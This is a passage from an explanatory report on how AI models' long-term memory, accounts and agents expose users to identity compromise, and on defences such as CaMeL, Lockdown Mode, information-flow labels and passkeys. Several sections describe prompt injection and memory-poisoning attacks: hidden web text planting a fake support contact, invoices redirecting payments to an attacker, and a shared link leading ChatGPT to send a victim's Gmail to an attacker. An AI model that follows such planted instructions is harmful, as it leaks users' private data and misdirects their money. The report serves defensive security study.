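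The researchers then loaded about 48 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack and mixed tasks from different areas. The share of affected tasks fell to between 0% and 5%. Mixing the tasks lowers the rate by itself, but every system did better on the same mixture with the history than without it. Each system now had many harmless entries it could retrieve instead of the planted one. This result is encouraging for long-time users, who have the most to lose.

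Low success rates per task still add up. The attack did best in this test against Memora, where it succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. Piet and colleagues saw no such weakening over 100 harmless sessions, perhaps because their planted entries were tied to a topic that eventually came up in every test.

Earlier figures may be too pessimistic for similar reasons. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that an attack called MINJA got more than 95% of its entries into memory, but that later researchers attributed the result to idealised conditions.

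### False details about people, payments and contacts

*Trojan Hippo* shows that a planted entry can collect facts an impostor could use. The evidence is weaker for entries that do harm by being false. Pulipaka and colleagues included invented personal details among their targets, such as $47,000 of credit card debt and a conviction for identity theft. Models stored these a little less often than commercial claims. In pooled results across several attacks and defences, GPT-5.4 stored the personal details 35% of the time and the commercial claims 43% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 8% and 12%. The team did not test whether a bank or employer would receive or believe the false details.

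A Princeton blog post describes research on cryptocurrency agents in which attackers planted their own payment address in an agent's memory. Making the agent ask its user for confirmation didn't help much, because the agent still offered the attacker's address as the default. This is direct evidence, at least in an experiment, that a corrupted memory can mislead the person who approves a payment. Extra security training for the agent cut the attack's success rate to about 2% on simpler tasks.

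The only example of false contact details is a scenario that Faizan, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. An assistant picks up a fake travel support company from hidden text on a web page and recommends it a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. Faizan did not try this on a real product.

He proposes scoring each new memory for risk before the assistant stores it. An unfamiliar contact adds 30 points, a contradiction with an existing entry adds 40, and any change to banking details or emergency contacts adds 20. If a document gave new bank details for the architect's builder, the entry could score 90, and the software would hold it until she confirmed it. A genuine change of bank would score just as high, so she would still have to call the builder on a number she already had. TechRadar objects that scoring makes hostile entries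 harder to plant but doesn't change how an agent treats one that gets through.

Outside the laboratory, companies have tried to plant memories for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Most came from buttons that offered an AI summary of a page and also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the attempts were made by real businesses rather than criminals. Microsoft did not count how many succeeded, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The closest to impersonation was one attempt that promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site.

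The way to find and remove a planted entry depends on the product. Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to check whether each explicit change to memory matches what the user asked for, and it records updates in a log that an employer's security staff can search. People with personal accounts mostly have to look through their saved memories and delete what they don't recognise. Changing the password doesn't remove the entry.

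## Takeover of the account, the device or the provider

An intruder who gets into the architect's account, her laptop or the company that runs her assistant can read her history without deceiving a model. Criminals have stolen chatbot logins from large numbers of infected computers, and in at least one case they also stole an agent's memory files. So far, only researchers have demonstrated takeovers through flaws in the assistant's website. Providers have leaked or handed over some users' data, but there is no public case of someone using that data to impersonate a user.

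### Flaws that opened ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a public link. In October 2026 the security company Parameter showed that a stranger could prepare a shared conversation that took over the ChatGPT session of anyone who opened it. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, reports that Parameter's code listed the victim's conversations, opened one the victim had never shared, and sent part of it to an outside server. ChatGPT is supposed to isolate content written by strangers from the signed-in site around it, but this isolation failed.

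Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI gave it the most serious rating and fixed it by 26 October, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). Parameter tested the flaw only between separate accounts and reported no real-world use. OpenAI paid a $5,000 reward. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) thought this was a bit low for such a serious flaw.

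The test took text from a conversation, not from long-term memory. But Goyal writes that an attacker could do anything on the site that the victim could, which presumably includes opening the memory summary and using any connected inbox.

Another security company, Check Point, did reach an inbox, through a flaw in ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a separate environment, and Check Point Research announced on 8 September 2026 that it had found a hidden channel between the environments of different accounts. It could use the channel to read another account's chat history, files and connected apps, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a test in which ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail and delivered it to the attacker's session while answering the victim's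 ordinary question. The only sign was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT logged after it had read the mail.

This attack involved some deception, because the victim's assistant had to follow a stranger's text, as in the prompt injection cases. It belongs in this section because the barrier between two customers' accounts also failed. OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the internal service responsible. Check Point says a later compromise of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, originated in the same service. The Hugging Face compromise was a real incident, but medianet does not connect it with the theft of any ChatGPT user's mail.

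Researchers found two more flaws of this kind, and OpenAI fixed both. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes how a single link could create an agent that worked under the victim's identity with access to her employer's connected apps. The agent persisted, so the victim would have had to find and delete it, and logging out would probably not have been enough. The other flaw bypassed ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI had introduced in June 2026 to limit leaks. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the flaw could expose chats silently until OpenAI fixed it on 18 September.

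Login protections could do little about these attacks. A second factor or a passkey checks who is logging in, and Parameter's victim had already logged in. Session expiry would have helped only if her session had ended before she opened the link, which is unlikely for someone who uses ChatGPT every day. Encryption between her browser and OpenAI didn't help because the attacker's code ran inside the browser, where the chats are decrypted. In Check Point's test, leaving Gmail unconnected would have protected the victim's email.

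eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a campaign, disclosed in May 2026, in which criminals bought search advertisements that led to a page on ChatGPT's own site. The page showed a fake notice about heavy traffic that told visitors to download a desktop app, which the criminals supplied.

### Logins stolen from infected computers

Malware known as an infostealer copies saved passwords, session cookies and sometimes whole files from a computer. Criminals sell the results in bundles called logs, usually one for each infected machine. Security companies that monitor these markets have counted chatbot logins since ChatGPT's first weeks:

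| Period | What the researchers found | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2,766 logs with ChatGPT accounts | Group-IB |
| May 2023 | 26,802 logs with ChatGPT accounts | Group-IB |
| January to October 2023 | At least 225,000 sets of OpenAI logins for sale | Group-IB |
| 2025 | More than 300,000 exposed ChatGPT logins | IBM |

The monthly figures come from Dark Reading's *100K+ Infected Devices Leak ChatGPT Accounts to the Dark Web*, the ten-month total from SC Media, and the last figure from IBM (2026). The two totals average about 22,500 logins a month in 2023 and 25,000 in 2025. ChatGPT's audience grew many times over between those years, so the risk to an individual user may well have fallen, although the two companies probably watch different markets. Not every stolen login would have opened an account, because some of the passwords will have been out of date and a second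 factor would have blocked many of the others.

A second factor doesn't stop a thief who has a session token, the secret that keeps a user logged in. Okta, which sells login and session protection, examined a batch of logs that criminals gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The logs came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

| Provider | Stolen session tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Machines |
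|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |

Okta counted OpenAI's tokens separately because they use another format. It found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them OpenAI's, and 555 unencrypted ones for various AI services. About half of these 3,492 tokens (1,843) had not expired.

The Google and Microsoft tokens cover the whole account, so the first two rows are weak evidence about assistants. A thief with a working Google token can probably read the victim's Gmail without going through Gemini. The Anthropic row is more informative, since those tokens open little besides Claude. Okta judged the tokens by their expiry dates and doesn't report trying to log in with them, so some "unexpired" tokens may no longer have worked because the user had signed out or the company had cancelled them.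 Every machine in the batch was infected, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common such thefts are among all users.

Short sessions reduce the damage if a thief is slow. Suppose a session lasts $T$ days from login regardless of use, and malware copies its token at a random moment. The chance that the token still works $d$ days later is

$$\Pr(\text{still works}) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

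If a session token is stolen at a random point in a 30-day session, a buyer who gets it ten days later has a two in three chance that it still works. A token from a one-day session would already have expired. But expiry doesn't stop a thief who copies the chat history within the hour, and if the service extends a session whenever someone uses it, the thief can keep the session open by using it.

Google added stronger encryption to Chrome in 2024, but according to Okta, infostealer developers quickly found ways around it. A newer method uses a cryptographic key to tie each session to one device, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Chrome for Windows has supported this method since March 2026, but each website also has to adopt it. Even then, malware could misuse the session from the infected computer.

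The recorded losses from these thefts are mostly bills for AI use. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a customer who was charged $25,000 for usage he had not authorised and an organisation that was charged nearly $1 million. Thieves resell access to expensive models, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the normal price. A buyer who wants cheap answers has no particular interest in the account holder's personal information.

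The stolen material would still be useful to someone who did. About 18% of the 44,791 tokens of one common type in Okta's batch contained readable personal information such as a name, phone number or email address, and that information doesn't expire with the token. Ryan Anschutz, who leads IBM's incident response team in North America, told IT Brew (2026) that an intruder in a chatbot account can watch what the victim is developing. He was talking about company secrets, but an intruder could also watch a private user's plans.

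### One stolen set of OpenClaw memories

Paubox dates the clearest real theft of an assistant's memory to 13 February 2026. Malware on one person's computer copied the files of OpenClaw, the agent that keeps its memory in plain text on the owner's machine. Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks infostealers, found the files among the stolen data. They included the main memory file, MEMORY.md, as well as the agent's behavioural rules, an access token, the owner's email address and a private cryptographic key.

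The thief may not have known what OpenClaw was. According to The Hacker News (2026), the malware was a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since late 2018. It took the OpenClaw files while searching broadly for sensitive-looking file names and types. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write malware modules specifically for agents like OpenClaw.

Hudson Rock's account of what the victim lost is partly inference. It says the memory files "likely" contained daily logs, private messages and calendar events, and its warning about a total compromise of the victim's digital identity comes from an automated assessment by its own AI system. An outsider could use the token to connect to the agent only if the owner had left the agent reachable from the internet. Hudson Rock has not reported that anyone used the files to impersonate the victim, so the case documents only the theft, from one person,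 of material that could be used for identity compromise. That is still more than the prompt injection cases document.

The usual protections hardly apply to files like these. Reading a text file requires no login, so there is no second factor to pass and no session to expire. Full-disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but while the owner is using it, malware running under her account can read whatever she can. If the architect used OpenClaw, her best protection would be to keep malware off the machine, and after an infection she would have to replace the keys and tokens as well as her passwords.

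### The company that runs the assistant

In February 2025 a seller on a criminal forum advertised 20 million OpenAI logins. The security company KELA traced the seller's sample to infostealers, and OpenAI found no evidence that the company itself had been breached.

The best-documented leak from OpenAI's own service came from a software bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. The bug may also have shown other users the names, email and billing addresses, and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug. The billing details would probably have been more useful to an impostor than the titles. In 2012 a hacker got into the journalist Mat Honan's Apple account by giving Apple's phone support his billing address and the last four digits of his card.

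A more serious claim has much weaker support. *URGENT*, a report on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd, says that during normal use ChatGPT gave a researcher another person's session and file data, including health information, and that the vendor confirmed the data were genuine. The report is the only evidence for either statement.

Staff and contractors can also read some conversations as part of their work. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors who reviewed chats with Meta's assistant had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. It did not accuse them of using the details to impersonate anyone. Google has told Gemini users that human reviewers read some chats, and that it may keep these chats for up to three years, detached from users' accounts, even if users delete their copies.

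A court can override a company's deletion rules. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In January 2026, a higher judge upheld an order to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Courts can also demand one person's data. Forbes reported in October 2025 on a federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user in a child-abuse investigation.

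Disclosure to lawyers and police is more a privacy problem than an identity compromise, because they don't want to impersonate the architect to her bank. Retention matters to identity mainly because a thief can steal any copy the company has kept. Her second factor and short sessions don't affect what the company's staff can read. Encryption on the company's servers protects against someone who steals a disk, but a provider that runs the model normally has to be able to decrypt her memory, so it can also produce that memory for a court. Deleting old material protects her better, if the company is free to delete it.

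### What memory adds to a stolen login

Chatbot accounts were worth stealing before they had long-term memory. In 2023 Group-IB's Dmitry Shestakov pointed out that ChatGPT kept all conversations by default, which could give anyone with the login a trove of sensitive information, as VPNOverview reports. A fair comparison therefore has to separate stored chats from memory:

| The user's settings | What an intruder can read after logging in |
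|---|---|
| Memory off, chats deleted | Account details and whatever she types from then on |
| Memory off, chats kept | Her old conversations, in her own words |
| Memory on, chats deleted | Remembered facts, some from chats she thought were gone |
| Memory on, chats kept, email connected | All of this, and her correspondence |

If a user keeps every chat, the assistant's memory mostly saves an intruder time. A typical user in Zaman and Hoque's study had a few hundred messages, which a patient intruder could read in an evening. The time saved matters more if the intruder has only a few minutes, for example because a stolen session is about to expire.

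Memory makes the largest difference for a user who regularly deletes her chats, because ChatGPT's saved memories remain after the chats are gone. Tenable notes that memory is on by default, so she may have saved memories without choosing to. If the architect deleted a chat about her mortgage last year, an intruder might still find her income in the saved memories. If she turns memory off but keeps three years of conversations, the intruder loses the summary but can still read the conversations it was based on.

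## Limits on what assistants keep and send

If the architect turned memory off and deleted her old conversations, an intruder in her account would find very little, but she would lose much of what makes the assistant useful to her. Most defences are compromises that keep fewer facts, divide them up, hide them from the provider or control what the assistant can send. None of them weakens the second premise of the argument, because neither the architect nor the provider decides what her phone company accepts as proof of identity.

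### Keeping less

Storing fewer facts weakens the first premise, that memory holds the facts and habits that others use to recognise the user. Anthropic never lets Claude save government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even if the user asks. If the user opts in to saving sensitive topics such as health, Claude shows a notice each time it saves one, and it removes all of these memories if the user turns the setting off.

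These categories come from concerns about privacy, and apart from the two kinds of number, they cover little of what identity checks ask about. Neither list includes a home town, a first pet's name or a father's middle name. Anthropic includes "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude is meant to remember, and security questions ask about those. A list designed to hinder impostors would leave out relatives' names and old addresses, but few people would want an assistant that forgot their relatives' names.

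The ban also covers only memory. If the architect types her passport number into a chat, the number presumably stays in the transcript, which Claude can search on paid plans. Chats in which Claude has used bank or similar accounts through its Personal Finance feature are an exception. Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything from those chats to memory or search them later.

Expiry dates would work fairly well for identity details, because people seldom repeat the facts used in static security questions. Anthropic offers organisations something similar. If an employer sets a retention period that covers chats, Claude's newer memory deletes any entry that hasn't been updated within that period. With a 90-day period, a birthplace that the architect mentioned once in January would be gone by May. Project memories are exempt and last until someone deletes the project.

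Deletion is harder to get right because one fact can be stored in several places. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes a fact come up less often but doesn't delete the original. The memory summary may also omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so a fact's absence from the summary doesn't prove that it is gone. If a user turns off the setting that draws on old chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from them for deletion within 30 days. But the chats themselves remain, and ChatGPT may extract the same information again if the user turns memory back on.

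Temporary chats are the easiest of these measures to use. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, they never create memories, though OpenAI may keep a copy of each chat for up to 30 days. ChatGPT can still read existing memories during a temporary chat unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. A hostile web page could therefore reach the same private data in a personalised temporary chat as in an ordinary one.

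In an unpersonalised chat, the only private data is whatever the user types or attaches, so the first condition for theft is mostly missing. Claude has a similar switch, which turns memory off for one chat and also stops Claude from searching old chats. Claude's incognito chats are a separate feature, and Anthropic says Claude can still read the user's profile preferences in them. When the architect wants a summary of an unfamiliar website, she loses almost nothing by using a chat without memory, because the summary doesn't depend on her life. She has to decide before the chat begins, because neither product lets her change the setting afterwards.

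### Dividing memory

Dividing an assistant's memory into compartments weakens the fourth premise, that one breach reaches everything. When a user creates a project in ChatGPT, she may be able to choose project-only memory. Chats inside the project and chats outside it then can't refer to each other.

Keeping facts in separate projects could make impersonation harder. Google's two best-remembered security questions are about city of birth and father's middle name. An impostor who has read both answers is estimated to pass about 59% of the time. If the answers are in separate projects and a hostile page reaches only one, the estimate falls to at most 12%. A stolen login opens every project, so the estimate remains 59% for an attacker who has one.

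Claude's projects are less separate by default. A chat in a project can use that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of other projects. A chat outside any project can use what Claude saved inside projects. To separate a project completely, the user must turn off "Use account memory" on its page. An attacker would therefore learn the most from a chat outside any project, where people are likely to ask quick questions about web pages.

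These compartments depend on how the user files her work, and the software doesn't work out what each task needs. If the architect wants to keep her health notes out of a shopping task, she must set up a project for health and remember to use it. A cautious user might also want memory in chat but not in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, because Cowork can do more than ordinary chat. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that no setting allows this, although she can turn memory off for individual tasks.

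### Shielding memory from the provider

Other measures protect against a breach of the company that runs the assistant. One is to keep the memory on the user's own device, as OpenClaw does. The provider then has no central store of users' memories for a breach to expose, but the user's device becomes the weak point. An infostealer has already copied OpenClaw's files from one.

Another option is to encrypt the memory with a key that the provider doesn't control. Some large Anthropic customers manage their own encryption keys, and their staff can't search past chats in Claude because the content is encrypted. This is a general problem with encrypted memory, since a provider's servers can't find the relevant passage in text they can't read.

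Sealed hardware is an attempt to get around that. Google explains in a technical brief that phones used to process the most sensitive material themselves, such as the content of the screen, but that newer features need models too large for a phone. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a protected part of Google's data centres for this purpose. It works roughly like this:

1. The server's hardware encrypts the working memory that the model uses and isolates it from the rest of the machine. InfoQ (2025) reports that the protection covers both the ordinary processors and Google's AI chips.
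2. The hardware proves to the user's device what software it is running, a step called remote attestation.
3. The device opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part.
4. Gemini processes the data there and returns the answer.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing have a similar purpose. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an outside assessment of Google's system found several weaknesses, which Google was working to mitigate in November 2025. The assessors still expected the system to protect users well against malicious insiders, and thought Google had limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". That exception matters for court orders because they are addressed to the whole organisation.

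None of these three measures prevents prompt injection, because the assistant still combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. To answer a question about the architect's tax return, the model has to read her notes in plain text, wherever it runs. If she also asks about a stranger's web page, that page goes into the same context. Remote attestation can establish that the genuine model is running on genuine hardware, but that model can still follow an instruction in the page and send her notes out through a channel the software permits.

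*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, June 2026), a research design, goes further and hides the raw data from the model. A gateway stores each protected value and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. To send an invoice, the model submits a request to send "invoice 42" to a particular address. A separate program checks that exact request against the rules, and only then replaces the number with the invoice. If the model has been misled and changes the recipient after approval, the program blocks the request.

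In a test of 496 cases using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, protected data leaked in 94% of cases without the defence and 3% with it. The share that leaked through the agents' memory fell from 52% to zero. The defence deliberately lets the model see summaries, because it can't plan without some information. The gateway replaces items such as account numbers and email addresses in these summaries, but it keeps the first 512 characters of an ordinary text field, so a short detail such as a pet's name could still get through.

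### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, restricts the last of the three conditions, the assistant's ability to send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it. In June it began offering the setting to personal accounts, including free ones.

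OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files | No downloads; the user's own uploads still work |
| Connected apps, on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections; finance and shopping-agent features are off |
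| Memory | No change |

Ordinary code enforces most of this, as it does Claude's rule about web addresses. If ChatGPT reads only a stored copy of a page, the page's owner receives no request, and so no data. Willison (2026) thought the setting looked really good because he sees removing one of the three conditions as the only way to deal with them.

Lockdown Mode weakens the fourth premise for thefts by prompt injection. On personal accounts it also weakens the third, the assistant's authority to act, because it turns off the agent and blocks many changes in connected apps. It doesn't help against an intruder with the architect's login, who can read what the assistant remembers about her on the screen. Hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make an answer wrong, so a false phone number would get through. The setting also doesn't cover network access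 by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

On accounts managed by an employer, Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow any app they don't trust. It also advises against letting ChatGPT make changes, even in trusted apps, unless they are sure an attacker couldn't see the result. For example, ChatGPT could leak data by writing it to a shared document that outsiders can open.

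OpenAI says the setting reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks. The Hacker News reported a flaw elsewhere in the application that bypassed the setting until it was fixed in September 2026. The Decoder quoted an earlier OpenAI help page as saying that prompt injection, the underlying problem, "is not currently a major risk", but the December 2026 version calls it a known security risk.

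### CaMeL

Lockdown Mode protects the user by switching features off. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", a design that tries to keep features on while preventing a stranger's text from controlling them.

The design grew out of a proposal that Willison made in 2023, which uses two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains what CaMeL adds. Suppose the architect asks her assistant to find the builder's address in his last email and send him the new site plan:

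1. The privileged model reads only her request. It writes a short program: get the last email, extract an address, send the plan to that address.
2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter rejects anything that isn't in the form of an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as having come from an email. Any value computed from it gets the same tag.
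5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address is one she already trusts, the message goes out. Otherwise the assistant can ask her.

A hostile email can't add a step to this program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the email. Willison's original proposal had that protection too. But the email could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the correct program would then send the plan to a thief. The tags and the policy are meant to catch this. CaMeL leaves the assistant's authority in place but makes it much harder for a stranger to use. It therefore weakens the fourth premise and the confused-deputy part of the third.

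With CaMeL, some tasks no longer work. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the text is hostile. They blame many of the failures on a policy that treats all outside data as equally dangerous. They also point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

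In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed. They also found gaps in its tracking, because a secret can influence what a program does without being copied. For example, an outsider may be able to infer something about the secret from a step the program skipped.

### What has followed CaMeL

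Garby and colleagues built a replacement on a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that in their model of the system labelled secrets can't affect public results, except for what an outsider might learn from a program's failure to finish. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Such a proof improves on a good test score, but it covers only what the labels describe, and a person still has to decide which data count as secret.

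*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) is the closest match for an assistant with long-term memory. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains a thief's account number, the hostile text saved on Monday leads the agent to pay the thief on Tuesday. The paper's system stores the invoice with a label that records how trustworthy it is. On Tuesday, the planning model sees a description of the stored item but not its content, and the label stays with the content when the plan uses it.

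This stopped nearly all the attacks, and it also stopped a lot of legitimate work:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded with the label checks | Tasks completed without the checks | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Series of requests that reuse stored results | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Most of the loss came from plans that took a value from outside, such as an account number, and used it in an action that required trusted data. Memory was a smaller problem. With the checks on, later requests still retrieved the stored item they needed in 89.9% of cases, down from 95.4%.

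Assistants increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, which creates another gap. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that a group of agents can be unsafe even if CaMeL protects each one. If one agent includes untrusted text in its request to another, the receiving agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The team ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these figures measure protection against attacks that add new actions, not against attacks that put a wrong address in an otherwise correct action.

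The approach works less well for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the entire plan before the system looked at the screen, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared or a click failed. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive page could still mislead the part of the system that reads the screen and lead the agent to take a harmful branch that the plan already allowed.

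Other work tries to lower the cost. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check CaMeL's plan before any tool runs, so that an unsafe plan fails early and the model can repair it. One of their rules for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \vee \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path through the plan", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted text. The check sometimes rejects a safe plan because it has to allow for a loop repeating any number of times. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving the sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. Splitting the work among more agents also limits how far the labels spread, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of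 the number of agents.

Protection also costs money. In tests of *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents, a task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without protection.

### Can a useful assistant do without the combination?

The strongest objection to these limits is that people want assistants because they combine private data, outside text and the ability to act. An assistant that pays an invoice has to take the amount and account number from a document somebody else wrote. Girrens and Wang concede that many legitimate tasks need actions to depend on untrusted data, and their own results support this. So does the assistant in *Trojan Hippo* that could no longer answer an email.

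Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities who propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They think the added security justifies the lost flexibility. That is probably true for a company that needs an agent to do one job, such as sorting invoices. The restriction is much less attractive to someone who bought a general assistant to avoid using a separate program for each job.

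OpenAI lets the user turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This has some merit, because few tasks need all three conditions at once. For example, an assistant can summarise a stranger's page without using memory, or draft a letter from memory without using the web. But the user has to recognise which kind of task she has started, and an attacker benefits whenever she gets it wrong.

Tallam and Miller propose that the software sort actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file would need a quick confirmation if outside data were involved, and sending an email or money would need stronger approval. They didn't test this on an assistant. The scheme's weak point is the person who approves the actions. CaMeL's designers list user fatigue among their own system's limitations, and Willison says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself after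 two decades in the field. Few of the testers in Anthropic's coding-agent study refused a dangerous command, so a scheme that requires frequent approval will protect people badly.

Better models may remain more useful under the same rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protection reduced usefulness less as the models became more capable, and only modestly with the strongest. That is encouraging for failures caused by a model's clumsy plan, but a more capable model can't remove a conflict between the task and the policy.

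The conflict is narrower than the benchmark scores suggest if the policy can use what the user has already approved. When the architect pays her regular builder, the policy can take his account number from her records and cap the payment, so his email needs to supply only the amount. A new supplier's account number has to come from outside her records, and the assistant can't tell from the invoice alone whether it is correct.

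## Login and recovery that do not depend on what the assistant knows

When an assistant asks the architect's bank to pay a new supplier, the bank can ask the architect to confirm. That helps only if the bank can tell that she is answering, and a pet's name or a code sent to her inbox is poor evidence of that. Banks, websites and employers can fix this themselves by checking for something her assistant doesn't have. These checks work even if the assistant's whole memory has leaked, and they weaken the argument's second premise, that relying parties accept remembered facts as proof.

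### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a phone or computer creates for one website. The website stores the public key. The private key stays on the user's device or in encrypted cloud storage that copies it to her other devices. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe a login, which goes roughly like this:

1. The website sends the browser a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
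2. The browser passes the challenge and the site's actual address to the authenticator, the software or hardware that holds the private key.
3. The user chooses the passkey and unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. The authenticator signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key and starts a session.

If $k$ is the private key, $K$ the public key, $c$ the challenge and $d$ the address, then

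$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(c, d), \qquad \text{the site accepts if } \text{Verify}_K(c, d, \sigma) \text{ succeeds}$$

A lookalike site has a different domain $d$, so the authenticator does not sign, even if the user misses the misspelt address. A texted code lacks this protection because the user can type it into a fake site, which can pass it on to the real one.

The device generates $k$ at random, so facts about the user's life are no help in guessing it. If $s$ is everything in her assistant's memory, then

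$$\Pr(k \mid s) = \Pr(k)$$

Reading the assistant's memory could raise an impostor's chance of answering a personal question correctly from a few per cent to the customer's own success rate. By contrast, the user can't reveal a private key in a chat, because she never sees it. Temoshok and colleagues require such keys to have a strength of at least 112 bits, which means the best known attack takes about $2^{112}$ steps, or 5 followed by 33 zeros.

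An impostor could guess a user's PIN from personal facts, for example if she uses her daughter's birthday. But the PIN only unlocks the key on her device, so the impostor would need the device too. The guidelines also allow at most ten wrong attempts in a row.

### What a passkey leaves exposed

A passkey protects the login but not the session that follows. An assistant working in the architect's browser can use that session, and malware can copy it. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services to treat an access token by itself as a sign that the user is present, since the token may remain valid long after she has left. A bank that follows this rule has to check again that she is present before it does anything important.

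An assistant may also be able to use the key. If it operates the architect's computer, it could start a passkey login and might need her only for the fingerprint or PIN. The authenticator reports whether it verified the user, but a website usually can't check that report, because few consumer authenticators supply signed evidence of how they work. Some products let people share passkeys, and the guidelines advise public services to assume that any synced passkey may be shared. If the architect shares her bank passkey with an assistant, the bank receives a valid signature from either of them and can't tell which one logged in.

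Attackers can also avoid the passkey altogether. Bhardwaj and Sastry found that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords rather than instead of them. Let $X$ be access to the account, $K$ the passkey, $P$ the password, $S$ a texted code and $R$ the recovery process. Then

$$X \Leftarrow K \vee (P \wedge S) \vee R$$

An attacker needs only one of these routes, so the site has to remove or strengthen the other two separately.

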